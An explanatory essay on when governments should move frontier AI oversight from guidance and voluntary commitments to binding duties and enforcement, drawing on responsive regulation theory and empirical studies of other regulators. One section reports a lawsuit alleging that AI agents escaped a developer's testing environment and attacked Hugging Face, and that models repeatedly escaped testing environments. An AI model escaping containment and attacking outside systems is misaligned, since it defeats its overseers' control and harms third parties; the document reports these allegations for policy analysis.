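# When AI safety oversight should move from guidance to binding enforcement

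## What escalation means: making a duty binding and punishing a breach

In regulation, escalation means moving to a more coercive measure. In AI safety, a government can escalate either by turning advice or a company's promise into a legal duty for every developer, or by using its legal powers against one developer that has broken a duty. Governments now oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models through a mix of official advice, voluntary promises and law, and they disagree about how much of each to use.

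### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A recent example is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic released only on a restricted basis in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

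The other basic terms are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single safety practice. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as a misuse filter or security for its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

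When Anthropic first published that threshold, no law required it to, so the commitment was voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Eight of the twenty companies are not on the list, and they face no penalty under the Seoul promise.

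Guidance is official advice on good practice that carries no penalty of its own if a company ignores it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may decline to sign, advises signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

A binding duty is a legal requirement, whether or not anyone yet enforces it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds.

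Enforcement means using legal powers against a company to make it comply or to punish a breach. It does not always need a law about AI. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a case in which a political consultant used AI to clone President Biden's voice and discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission used a 1991 statute on robocalls to fine the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million.

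Voluntary and binding regimes often include much the same obligations. CSIS compared nine frameworks, among them state laws and bills, the European code and the Seoul commitments, and found four obligations in all of them: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. Escalation therefore changes the consequences of failing to meet obligations, but may leave the obligations themselves almost unchanged.

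### Who decides, and on what evidence

A legislature, or a minister or agency with power to make rules, decides whether advice should become a duty for everyone. An enforcer, such as an inspectorate, a prosecutor or an attorney general, decides whether one company's conduct calls for a sanction under an existing duty. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a standard work on how regulators secure compliance, makes a similar distinction. It describes one ordered set of sanctions for the single firm and a "more fundamental" one for the entire industry, which runs from self-regulation up to detailed commands with automatic punishment.

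A rule-maker needs evidence of how serious the harm is and whether the industry as a whole is dealing with it voluntarily, even if no company has behaved badly. Wildeford describes AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if all took care, but any one that cuts corners gains speed and market share on the rest, which puts pressure on careful companies to follow. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition among its reasons. If companies across the industry face this pressure, that is a reason to impose a duty on all of them, including the well-meaning ones.

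An enforcer asks the narrower questions of what a company did, whether it breached a duty that applied at the time, and whether it put things right when told to. The size of the risk may affect the penalty, but the enforcer does not normally have to prove again that the activity needs regulating.

### Hard hats and welding fumes

British workplace safety offers an example of both decisions. In July 1974 a member of Parliament asked the government to make helmets compulsory on building sites. The minister, Harold Walker, declined because the risk from falling objects on many sites was not great enough to justify a law, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. In July 1983 the construction industry's advisory committee recommended making helmets compulsory, but the following May ministers were still waiting for formal advice (Hansard, 1984). The government made *The Construction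 (Head Protection) Regulations 1989* in November 1989, and they took effect on 30 March 1990.

That rule-making decision covered employers across the industry, and the case for it was also industry-wide. Before the regulations, "concerted efforts" to get workers to wear helmets voluntarily had little effect, according to HBF's *HSE consultation on revocation of Head Protection & Tower Crane Notification Regulations*, a housebuilders' summary of a later official review. Deaths from head injury on construction sites then fell from an average of 48 a year in the four years to 1989/90 to 14 a year about two decades later. Non-fatal major head injuries fell much less, from 165 a year to 130. The rule probably explains only part of the fall, because this is a simple before-and-after comparison and building work changed in other ways over the period. Wearing helmets became a habit on most sites,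 backed by the threat of a penalty, and the regulations rarely had to be enforced. Over 13 years, inspectors cited them in 33 notices and prosecutors relied on them three times.

Enforcement decisions are easier to see in a case from workplace safety. On 29 August 2024 inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, visited Samson Containers, a skip maker in Lancashire. They found high-intensity welding without ventilation to extract the fumes, and no assessment of the risk from noise. Inspectors may just give advice about a minor fault, but here they served improvement notices, which are formal orders to correct a fault. They returned several times and found that the company had done nothing to comply with the notices on welding fumes and hearing checks. HSE prosecuted, and in June 2026 a magistrates' court convicted the company and fined it £30,000,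 as HSE's *Skip manufacturer fined £30,000 after failing to protect workers from carcinogenic fumes* reports.

Every step from the visit to the fine was an enforcement decision. The rules already existed when the inspectors arrived. In 1974 Parliament had made it an offence to ignore an improvement notice, and the noise regulations dated from 2005. The court had to decide whether this employer had obeyed two notices, not whether employers in general should protect welders from fumes.

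### Both decisions in one week in California

In November 2026 California took both kinds of step within three days. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape and had misled the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

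Two days later the governor's office published recommendations for the whole industry, none of which is law yet. They include state-set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies them by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments, and by criticising the federal government's voluntary approach.

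The same events can support both making a duty binding and punishing a breach, but not equally. The attorney general says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents so concentrated in one company are a good reason to take that company to court, but a weaker reason to impose a duty on every company, unless its rivals test their models in similar ways and have been luckier or less forthcoming.

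SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, was already in force when the attack happened but did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general's complaint instead cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A duty can be binding, in force and backed by penalties and still not cover the conduct people are most worried about.

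### Between advice and sanction

Much of frontier AI oversight falls between pure advice and punishment. A legislature can create a duty and postpone the power to punish breaches of it. The European Union did this with its duties on general-purpose models, which applied for a year before the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Such a gap gives companies time to prepare, but in the meantime a company that breaches a duty risks little beyond its reputation.

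A regulator that has the power to punish does not have to start by using it. The Commission's AI Office began with information requests, which are formal demands for documents or answers. It sent them on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are a form of enforcement, though nobody has yet paid a fine. A regulator may also choose not to use a power even when the conditions for using it are met, which is known as forbearance.

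Guidance can have legal weight without being compulsory. Under the European AI Act, a developer that follows the voluntary code of practice can use this as evidence that it meets its legal duties. A developer that doesn't follow the code has the same duties but more to prove, because it must show another way of meeting them.

SB 53 combines voluntary and compulsory elements differently. The law specifies which topics a developer's safety framework must cover and requires the developer to follow the framework, but the developer writes most of the content. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar approach, which they called enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state steps in when a firm fails to enforce them on itself. If no authority has to approve the rules, a company can make a breach less likely by promising little.

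Liability suits can punish a developer without any regulator. If a company's AI created a computer worm that did damage, the victims could sue for negligence, and the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Wildeford notes that courts often judge this by what similar companies do. A voluntary practice that becomes common can therefore turn into a legal standard, even for a firm that never signed up to it. Promises may also count against the company that made them. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound. But a company that expects courts to hold it to its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Negligence suits also generally come after the harm, which is a serious limitation where the harm could be very large.

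### What has to be settled before escalating

There is a fair amount of agreement on moving beyond self-regulation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough without government intervention, such as an authority able to sanction non-compliance. In February 2025, Wildeford also expected voluntary commitments to evolve into binding rules, but warned against rushing to regulate what people do not understand. The harder problem is timing, which depends on whether the risk is understood, what harm delay could do, and which signals should count as grounds for escalation.

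Walker refused a general rule in 1974 because he thought he understood the risk from falling objects and judged it too small on many sites. There is more uncertainty with frontier AI, including about what the models can do and which safeguards work.

People can be harmed while regulators wait for better evidence. Nearly seven years passed between the advisory committee's recommendation on helmets and the regulations taking effect, and in the last four of those years head injuries killed about 48 construction workers a year. But acting early also carries risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies, while a late one can leave society exposed to serious risks. Escalating over a risk that turns out to be absent or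 slight is a false alarm, and failing to escalate over one that turns out to be serious is a missed alarm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a partial solution because it requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

Signals that could justify escalation include a test result that crosses a capability threshold, a broken promise, and a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A government can weigh such signals as they come in, or it can name a trigger, which is a condition stated in advance that requires or permits escalation once it is met.

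## How an enforcement ladder is meant to work

Regulators and scholars have long argued about whether companies obey the law because they fear punishment or because someone persuades them to. Ayres and Braithwaite tried to settle the argument by proposing that a regulator start with persuasion, turn to tougher measures if the company refuses to cooperate, and return to persuasion once the company reforms. Under their proposal, the regulator should also keep a very severe sanction in reserve.

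An enforcement ladder ranks these measures by severity. In their main example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and permanent loss of the licence. They drew the ladder as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom. The case against Samson Containers roughly followed this pattern, although the inspectors skipped simple advice and began with formal notices.

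In this theory, the lower rungs work because companies know about the upper ones. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers that they almost never used. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. The book calls such agencies "benign big guns". The study could not measure whether they secured better compliance than the others, so it is evidence that some regulators combine persuasion with severe powers, but not that doing so improves compliance.

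A regulator needs milder sanctions as well as severe ones. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the air, it cannot plausibly do so over an ordinary breach, and the station knows this. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a penalty it could impose. They also discourage stalling, because a company that holds out for a better deal faces a higher penalty the longer it waits.

### Why persuasion comes first but needs a threat behind it

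Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, they said that the law required it or that the change was good for the residents. Threats can make people like this less cooperative. The book gives the example of an honest taxpayer who misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, he resists. If the auditor assumes he made a mistake, he will probably apologise and pay.

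Resentment can spread through an industry as companies teach one another how to resist. They look for loopholes, the government writes more detailed rules to close them, and those rules have loopholes of their own. Punishment also uses up resources, and a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than in mines. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* adds that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, a reason that fits frontier AI well.

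But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite quote Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the dishonest 5 per cent faced a credible threat of punishment. These figures are one official's impression of one wartime programme, and nobody has made a similar estimate for AI developers.

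Some companies break rules because they are incompetent, and neither appeals to conscience nor fines will fix that. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, gives the example of a nuclear plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. The top of the ladder therefore includes measures that remove a person or company from the activity.

### The arithmetic of repeated dealings

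The political scientist John Scholz reached much the same strategy by assuming that companies care only about money. In his example, which Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce, a factory has to cut its sulphur pollution. If the regulator is flexible and the factory makes an honest effort, the factory spends $2 million a year and removes 100 tons. If the factory cheats a flexible regulator, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the regulator turns strict on an honest factory and demands the legally required equipment on top of the factory's own solution, the factory spends $4 million and removes 125 tons. If the regulator is strict and the factory cheats, the factory spends $3 million and removes 75 tons.

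In a single encounter, each side does better by being hostile, whatever the other does, so they end up with 75 tons for $3 million when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million. If they deal with each other every year, the regulator can be strict in the year after the factory cheats and flexible again once it cooperates. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. It makes cheating less attractive because the factory has to weigh the $1 million it saves now against higher costs later.

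A simple formula adds the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a company gains g once by evading a duty. The regulator detects the breach with probability q, and the company then bears an extra cost s in every later period, for instance from closer inspection. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar due next period is worth to the company today. It is low if the company is impatient, or if it doubts that it will still be dealing with this regulator. All the later costs together are worth s × (d + d² + d³ + …) today, which equals s × d/(1−d). The company complies if

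q × d/(1−d) × s ≥ g.

Let g = 100, s = 20 and q = 0.5. At d = 0.95, the threat is worth 0.5 × 19 × 20 = 190, which is more than the gain of 100, so the company complies. If the company is slightly less patient, with d = 0.9, the threat is worth 0.5 × 9 × 20 = 90, less than half as much, and the company evades. The regulator could restore compliance by raising the chance of detection to 0.6, which makes the threat worth 108.

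This calculation assumes that punishment never ends, even if the company reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to forgive, partly because continuing to punish a company that now obeys the law makes the state look vindictive. But forgiveness weakens the threat. If the extra cost stops after ten periods, the threat at d = 0.95 falls from 190 to 76, which is too small to deter. The cost would have to last 15 periods to deter the company. A forgiving regulator must therefore catch more breaches or punish more heavily while the punishment lasts. The table gives the smallest extra cost per period that makes compliance pay, with g = 100 and q = 0.5.

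| Length of punishment | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 211 | 222 | 400 |
| Five periods | 47 | 54 | 206 |
| Permanent | 11 | 22 | 200 |

A small but lasting penalty is enough to deter a patient company. Permanent punishment deters a very impatient company hardly any better than five periods of punishment, so the sanction has to be large and come soon.

### Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

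For the ladder to work, the company and the regulator must keep dealing with each other, breaches must come to light, the top sanction must be believable, and the regulator must have time to move up the ladder. Frontier AI best meets the first condition, because so few companies are involved. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American advocacy group's plan for a federal law, covers only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole instead of focusing narrowly on the properties of its models. This would also help, because a breach over one model could then affect how the regulator treats the next.

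Competition may undo much of this advantage. A company that expects the winner of a race to take most of the market within two years, or fears that it will run out of money first, has little reason to care about costs in year five. Its position is closer to the last column of the table than to the first. Close and regular contact also creates a risk that the regulator will come to serve the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage such capture, and even corruption.

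Detection is a more serious weakness. Developers do much of their riskiest work internally, where a regulator may learn of a breach only if the company reports it. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) describes a similar problem in British sea fishing. Inspectors could check only a very small share of vessels, so quota enforcement relied on crews to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive.

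The form of AI rules adds to the difficulty. Almost all Western AI regulation so far is management-based, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), meaning it requires companies to have procedures for handling risk instead of setting the result they must achieve. Good procedures reduce risk without eliminating it, so an accident does not prove a breach, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators therefore struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt the required documents and committees but carry on much as before, so regulators cannot rely on paperwork alone to establish compliance. The same review finds that companies often start to prepare when they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it, so a credible prospect of moving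 up the enforcement ladder can have some effect by itself.

A larger fine cannot always make up for poor detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a one-off decision under Indian data-protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator finds and punishes costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. Compliance is therefore cheaper if the chance that a breach occurs, is detected and is punished is above about 3 per cent. Since the fine is already large, the weak point is the regulator's capacity to find breaches. A frontier developer might gain far more from evasion than it saves on compliance, for example if skipping tests puts it months ahead of a rival. Both the fine and the chance of detection would then have to be higher.

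Starting gently can help a regulator detect breaches. Braithwaite saw safety directors in mines and nursing staff in care homes take inspectors aside to point out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little. Informants also had a reason to talk, because they expected the regulator to punish other people before them. A regulator that never punishes can't give them that reason. Safety staff in AI companies could play the same role if they know about the breach and trust the regulator to protect them.

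The most severe sanctions for a frontier developer would be orders to withdraw a model or stop training one. The European Commission can already restrict access to models. But a government might hesitate to order the withdrawal of a model that thousands of businesses rely on, because this would hurt them as well as the developer. Baldwin and Black make this point about revoking a major utility's licence, a penalty so drastic that the threat may not be believable. An order to delay the developer's next release or switch off one dangerous capability would be easier to carry out, so the threat would be more believable.

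Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Samson was convicted almost two years after the first inspection, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, by California's account. Some harms are also permanent. If a thief copies a model's weights, penalizing the developer later won't get them back. The formula leaves this out because it compares the company's gain only with its punishment, not with the harm to everyone else. A threat that deters nearly every breach is good enough for welding fumes, but may not be if a single breach could be catastrophic.

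### When to skip steps

Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) argue in *Smart regulation* that gradual escalation is wrong in two situations. The first is when there is a serious risk of imminent and irreversible loss, or of catastrophic damage. The second is when the regulator has only one chance to influence the company, as with a small employer that inspectors rarely visit. Frontier developers are easy to find, but some of their decisions happen only once. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a warning letter the following week would be useless.

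Baldwin and Black add that a regulator wastes time and money by starting with advice if evidence shows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore it. Skipping advice for this reason requires the regulator to judge firms' motives correctly. Ayres and Braithwaite are sceptical that it can, because the same manager can be public-spirited in one meeting and greedy in the next. They prefer to try persuasion first and judge the company by its response.

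Braithwaite's 2005 paper recommends starting with dialogue, the lowest rung, even when a company flouts nuclear safety duties and puts thousands of lives at risk, unless there are compelling reasons to do otherwise. People are more likely to accept a punishment as fair, and to obey afterwards, if the regulator tried talking first. Both sides therefore accept exceptions and disagree mainly about how readily to make them.

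Much of that disagreement disappears if the regulator separates stopping a danger from punishing the company. It can order a developer to halt a test or postpone a release at once, and then discuss what went wrong and whether anyone deserves a penalty. A company that loses revenue will still feel punished, and the danger may turn out not to be real. Emergency orders should therefore last only a short time, be open to appeal, and apply only to harm that is both severe and hard to reverse. The harm from a late report or an incomplete document is neither, so the regulator has good reason to start with a conversation in those cases.

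Another argument for skipping steps concerns industry-wide rules. Ayres and Braithwaite want governments to try self-regulation first and add compulsion gradually, which suggests that the first binding duties will be mild. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some versions of the model, a legal minimum leads to less safety than no rule because the first company changes its strategy in response. This can happen even if the minimum is below the level of safety that the companies under the rule had already chosen. The paper proves that the effect is possible, not that it is common, but lawmakers still have reason to check whom a weak rule covers before they treat it as a harmless first step.

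### Third parties and competing pressures

Scholz's game has only two players. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky added others in their 1998 book on "smart regulation" by giving the pyramid three sides, one for government, one for industry self-regulation, and one for outsiders such as insurers, customers and campaign groups. If one side has no suitable penalty, another may have one.

The American nuclear industry shows how this can work. After a near meltdown, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. The institute used training, peer pressure and shaming, which were not enough for some plants. Gunningham and Sinclair describe how, after five years of frustration, the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute was better placed to apply milder pressure, but only the state could threaten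 closure. In frontier AI, insurers or large customers could insist on outside testing, though they would be less help to a regulator if they also wanted the newest model as soon as possible.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party mainly to guard against regulatory capture. They proposed giving a public interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety, the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to sue. Critics reply that such groups may not represent the public, and may become shadow regulators or cause gridlock. In frontier AI, sharing this information would also create a security problem, because some of it could help people misuse a model. The group might have to rely on vetted experts or accept less information than the regulator gets.

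Baldwin and Black doubt that a company's response to the regulator should guide enforcement so completely. Competition or industry culture may influence the company more than the regulator does. The regulator may also fail to escalate because it lacks money, evidence, legal powers or political support. Where several agencies share a task, as three did for cattle identification in Britain, the company may not know which to listen to. A frontier developer that answers to American states, federal agencies and the European Union could have the same difficulty.

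Under their alternative, "really responsive" regulation, regulators should also consider five things: how firms think, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, how well the regime is performing, and how all of these change. This is more realistic than a two-player game, but harder to run. It may also weaken the ladder, since a company that cannot predict what the regulator will do next has less reason to behave well now. Even the simpler theory is easier to endorse than to practise. Ivec and Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, list dozens of applications without evaluating their success, and Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, found little tit for tat taking place.

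### Fairness between firms

An enforcement ladder can lead regulators to treat companies unequally. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose argument Baldwin and Black summarise, objects that the penalty depends on how cooperative a company is rather than how much harm it did. Suppose one AI developer lets thieves steal a dangerous model but apologises and helps the investigators, while another refuses to hand over a minor test report. A regulator that looked only at cooperation would be lenient with the first and punish the second.

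Ayres and Braithwaite accept that regulators could abuse this discretion. They want independent courts to hear appeals, and legislatures to cap sanctions and specify which offences each sanction applies to. These limits prevent the harshest treatment of minor breaches, but not excessive leniency towards a cooperative company that has caused serious harm. Published guidelines could address that by basing the lowest available rung on the seriousness of the breach, and how far the regulator goes above it on the company's cooperation. Baldwin and Black warn that such guidelines can burden regulators with procedure and settle important policy questions with little democratic scrutiny. The risk seems worth taking in frontier AI, where a few companies compete directly and each will notice if the regulator treats another more leniently.

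## What studies of other regulators found

The enforcement ladder has supporters in many fields, but few researchers have tested it as a whole. Most of the evidence concerns parts of it, such as harsher treatment of repeat offenders, and comes from pollution control, workplace safety and competition law.

### Harsher treatment of repeat offenders

The most detailed figures on escalation come from American air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels the plants with the worst or most persistent breaches "high priority violators" and treats them more harshly. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that without this escalation, damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its present level would require fines to rise by 519 per cent. Both figures are model predictions, because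 the EPA did not stop escalating.

A plant can be labelled a high priority violator for one serious breach, such as operating without a required permit, or for being a "chronic or recalcitrant" offender. It loses the label only after it resolves all its outstanding violations, including minor ones. The working paper behind Blundell and colleagues' article has slightly different headline figures and gives averages for 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8 per cent of compliant plants, 23 per cent of ordinary violators and 40 per cent of high priority violators. The average quarterly fine, counting plants that paid nothing, was $610 for an ordinary violator and $8,050 for a high priority one.

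One Texas oil refinery got the label in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and benzene leaked out. The next year it had a small release, much like earlier ones, and regulators doubled the fine because of the label. They removed the label in 2013, after the refinery had invested twice in pollution control.

In the model, a plant in breach decides each quarter whether to pay to cut its pollution or to wait and bear the inspections, fines and stigma. Of the high priority violators that invested, 49 per cent were back in compliance a quarter later, 26 per cent had become ordinary violators and 25 per cent were still high priority violators. The researchers used records from about 108,000 plants to estimate the costs that would explain the plants' choices. In the simplest version of the model, an investment was as costly to a plant as a $480,000 fine, and a quarter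 as a high priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, not counting the extra fines and inspections that came with that status. The researchers then changed the fines in the model and calculated how the plants would respond.

In the version without escalation, similar plants in breach face the same fines whatever their history, and being labelled a high priority violator carries no penalty in itself. The effect of removing escalation depends heavily on how much plants' costs differ. If all plants have the same costs, damage rises by only 21 per cent. If costs vary, the share of plants that are high priority violators rises from 1.3 per cent to 30 per cent, and damage more than doubles. Escalation helps because the regulator cannot see which plants would find it expensive to clean up. Plants with low costs invest while fines are still small, and the others hold out until fines rise.

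The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error on the 30 per cent figure is about 12 percentage points, and the model leaves out small improvements and assumes that plants weigh costs rationally. The model also gives little support for raising fines further, since doubling them for high priority violators would reduce damage by less than 3 per cent.

Research on American water pollution seems to support the opposite conclusion. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that a little extra enforcement deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at plants that rarely offend. They attribute this to the burden of imposing penalties, which take up staff time and provoke appeals and political pressure. Threatening a plant that seldom offends adds little to that burden because the regulator seldom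 has to carry out the threat.

Suppose one plant commits 20 violations a year and another commits 2, and the expected penalty for each violation rises from $5,000 to $6,000. The first plant cuts its violations to 18, so its yearly penalties rise from $100,000 to $108,000. The second cuts its violations to 1.7, so its penalties rise from $10,000 to $10,200. If the regulator's costs grow in proportion to the penalties it imposes, preventing a violation costs six times as much at the first plant as at the second ($4,000 of extra penalties against $667). The first plant still cuts more violations (2 against 0.3), as frequent violators did in the real data.

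The two findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies asked different questions. Blundell and colleagues compared the present system with one that had no escalation. Shimshack and Ward asked where a regulator that already punishes frequent violators severely should spend additional money. The results suggest that escalation is useful but that making it steeper may achieve little. The studies also had different aims, since one measured the damage from pollution and the other counted violations regardless of the harm each did.

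### Firms that see the regulator as strong and fair

These models leave out the other half of the theory, that companies cooperate more with a regulator they regard as fair. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, was a good place to test this. Its chairman from 1995 to 2003, Allan Fels, aggressively publicised cases against companies in the media. He thought fear of exposure would deter misconduct, while business critics complained of trial by media and said the publicity would destroy goodwill.

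In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) surveyed large Australian businesses shortly after Fels retired. They sent questionnaires to 2,321 companies and received 999 usable replies, a response rate of 43 per cent. They sorted 898 of the companies into three groups by their opinion of the regulator. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Saw it as threatening | Saw it as unthreatening | Saw it as professional |
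|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Enforcement is likely and severe | 3.49 | 2.57 | 3.52 |
| The regulator is just | 2.80 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| The regulator is accommodating | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.62 |

The "professional" group comes closest to what the theory recommends, because these companies saw the regulator as both strong and fair. In the survey, they reported about the same level of compliance management as the companies that felt threatened. Compliance management includes training staff, investigating failures and giving compliance officers access to top managers. But the professional group felt a stronger duty to obey the law and was less inclined to resist the regulator. The companies that saw the regulator as unthreatening had weaker compliance management, even after the researchers allowed for company size and resources.

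Only some kinds of flexibility went with better results. Companies that thought the regulator was willing to change its mind and reluctant to go to court tended to have weaker compliance management. Companies that found it accommodating had better compliance management but were also more resistant.

The survey cannot establish what caused what. Companies that already take the law seriously may think better of the regulator, and one manager answered for each company. The questions were about procedures and attitudes, so a company with excellent paperwork could still have been breaking the law. A company's compliance management was also more closely linked to its resources than to its opinion of the regulator.

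In their 2009 test of the theory, Nielsen and Parker asked firms how the regulator had reacted to them during investigations. Where they did find tit for tat, a small amount of evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour, but not their attitudes. A more conciliatory approach based on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm through discussion, improved attitudes but not behaviour. A regulator that wants to improve both may therefore need both approaches, though the evidence for tit for tat is thin.

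### How one company's fine affects the others

A fine may also change the behaviour of companies that did not pay it. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the researchers could see most violations even without an inspection. Between 1988 and 1996 regulators imposed 24 fines on these mills, averaging $48,000.

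In the year after a fine, the violation rate among mills across the state fell by about two-thirds. Most of the drop came from an effect on all the mills, which by itself reduced violations by 64 per cent in the first year and 27 per cent in the second. The researchers could not detect any further effect on the mill that had paid the fine. They explain that mill managers did not know how strict their regulator was, and learned from what happened to neighbouring mills.

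Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. The mills received only 44 of these, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits poorly with a theory that relies on warnings as an early step in enforcement.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the two-thirds figure. It rests on only two dozen fines, and regulators did not choose their timing at random. A fine tends to follow a run of violations, so some of the later fall may just be the end of a bad spell. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between mills, among other things, but a state may also have become stricter in ways that their data did not capture. Violations were also rare, with only a little over 2 per cent of mills in breach in an average month, so even a two-thirds fall meant that perhaps one or two mills in a hundred changed their behaviour.

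### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

Experiments avoid many of these problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator could close plants or cut off their utilities, but it had too few inspectors to visit them all as often as the rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes how researchers randomly divided 960 heavily polluting plants into two groups. The 481 plants in the first group were to receive about three inspections a year, while the regulator treated the other 479 as usual. The extra inspections had to be spread randomly across the first group, so officials could not target the plants they suspected most.

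*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspection increased compliance only slightly. Inspections assigned at random found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose. When officials could choose which plants to inspect, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper, a random inspection cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because the regulator saved its expensive penalties for extreme cases.

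The researchers then used a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, while the experiment measured the weak effect of the extra visits. The regulator also had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the model predicted that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

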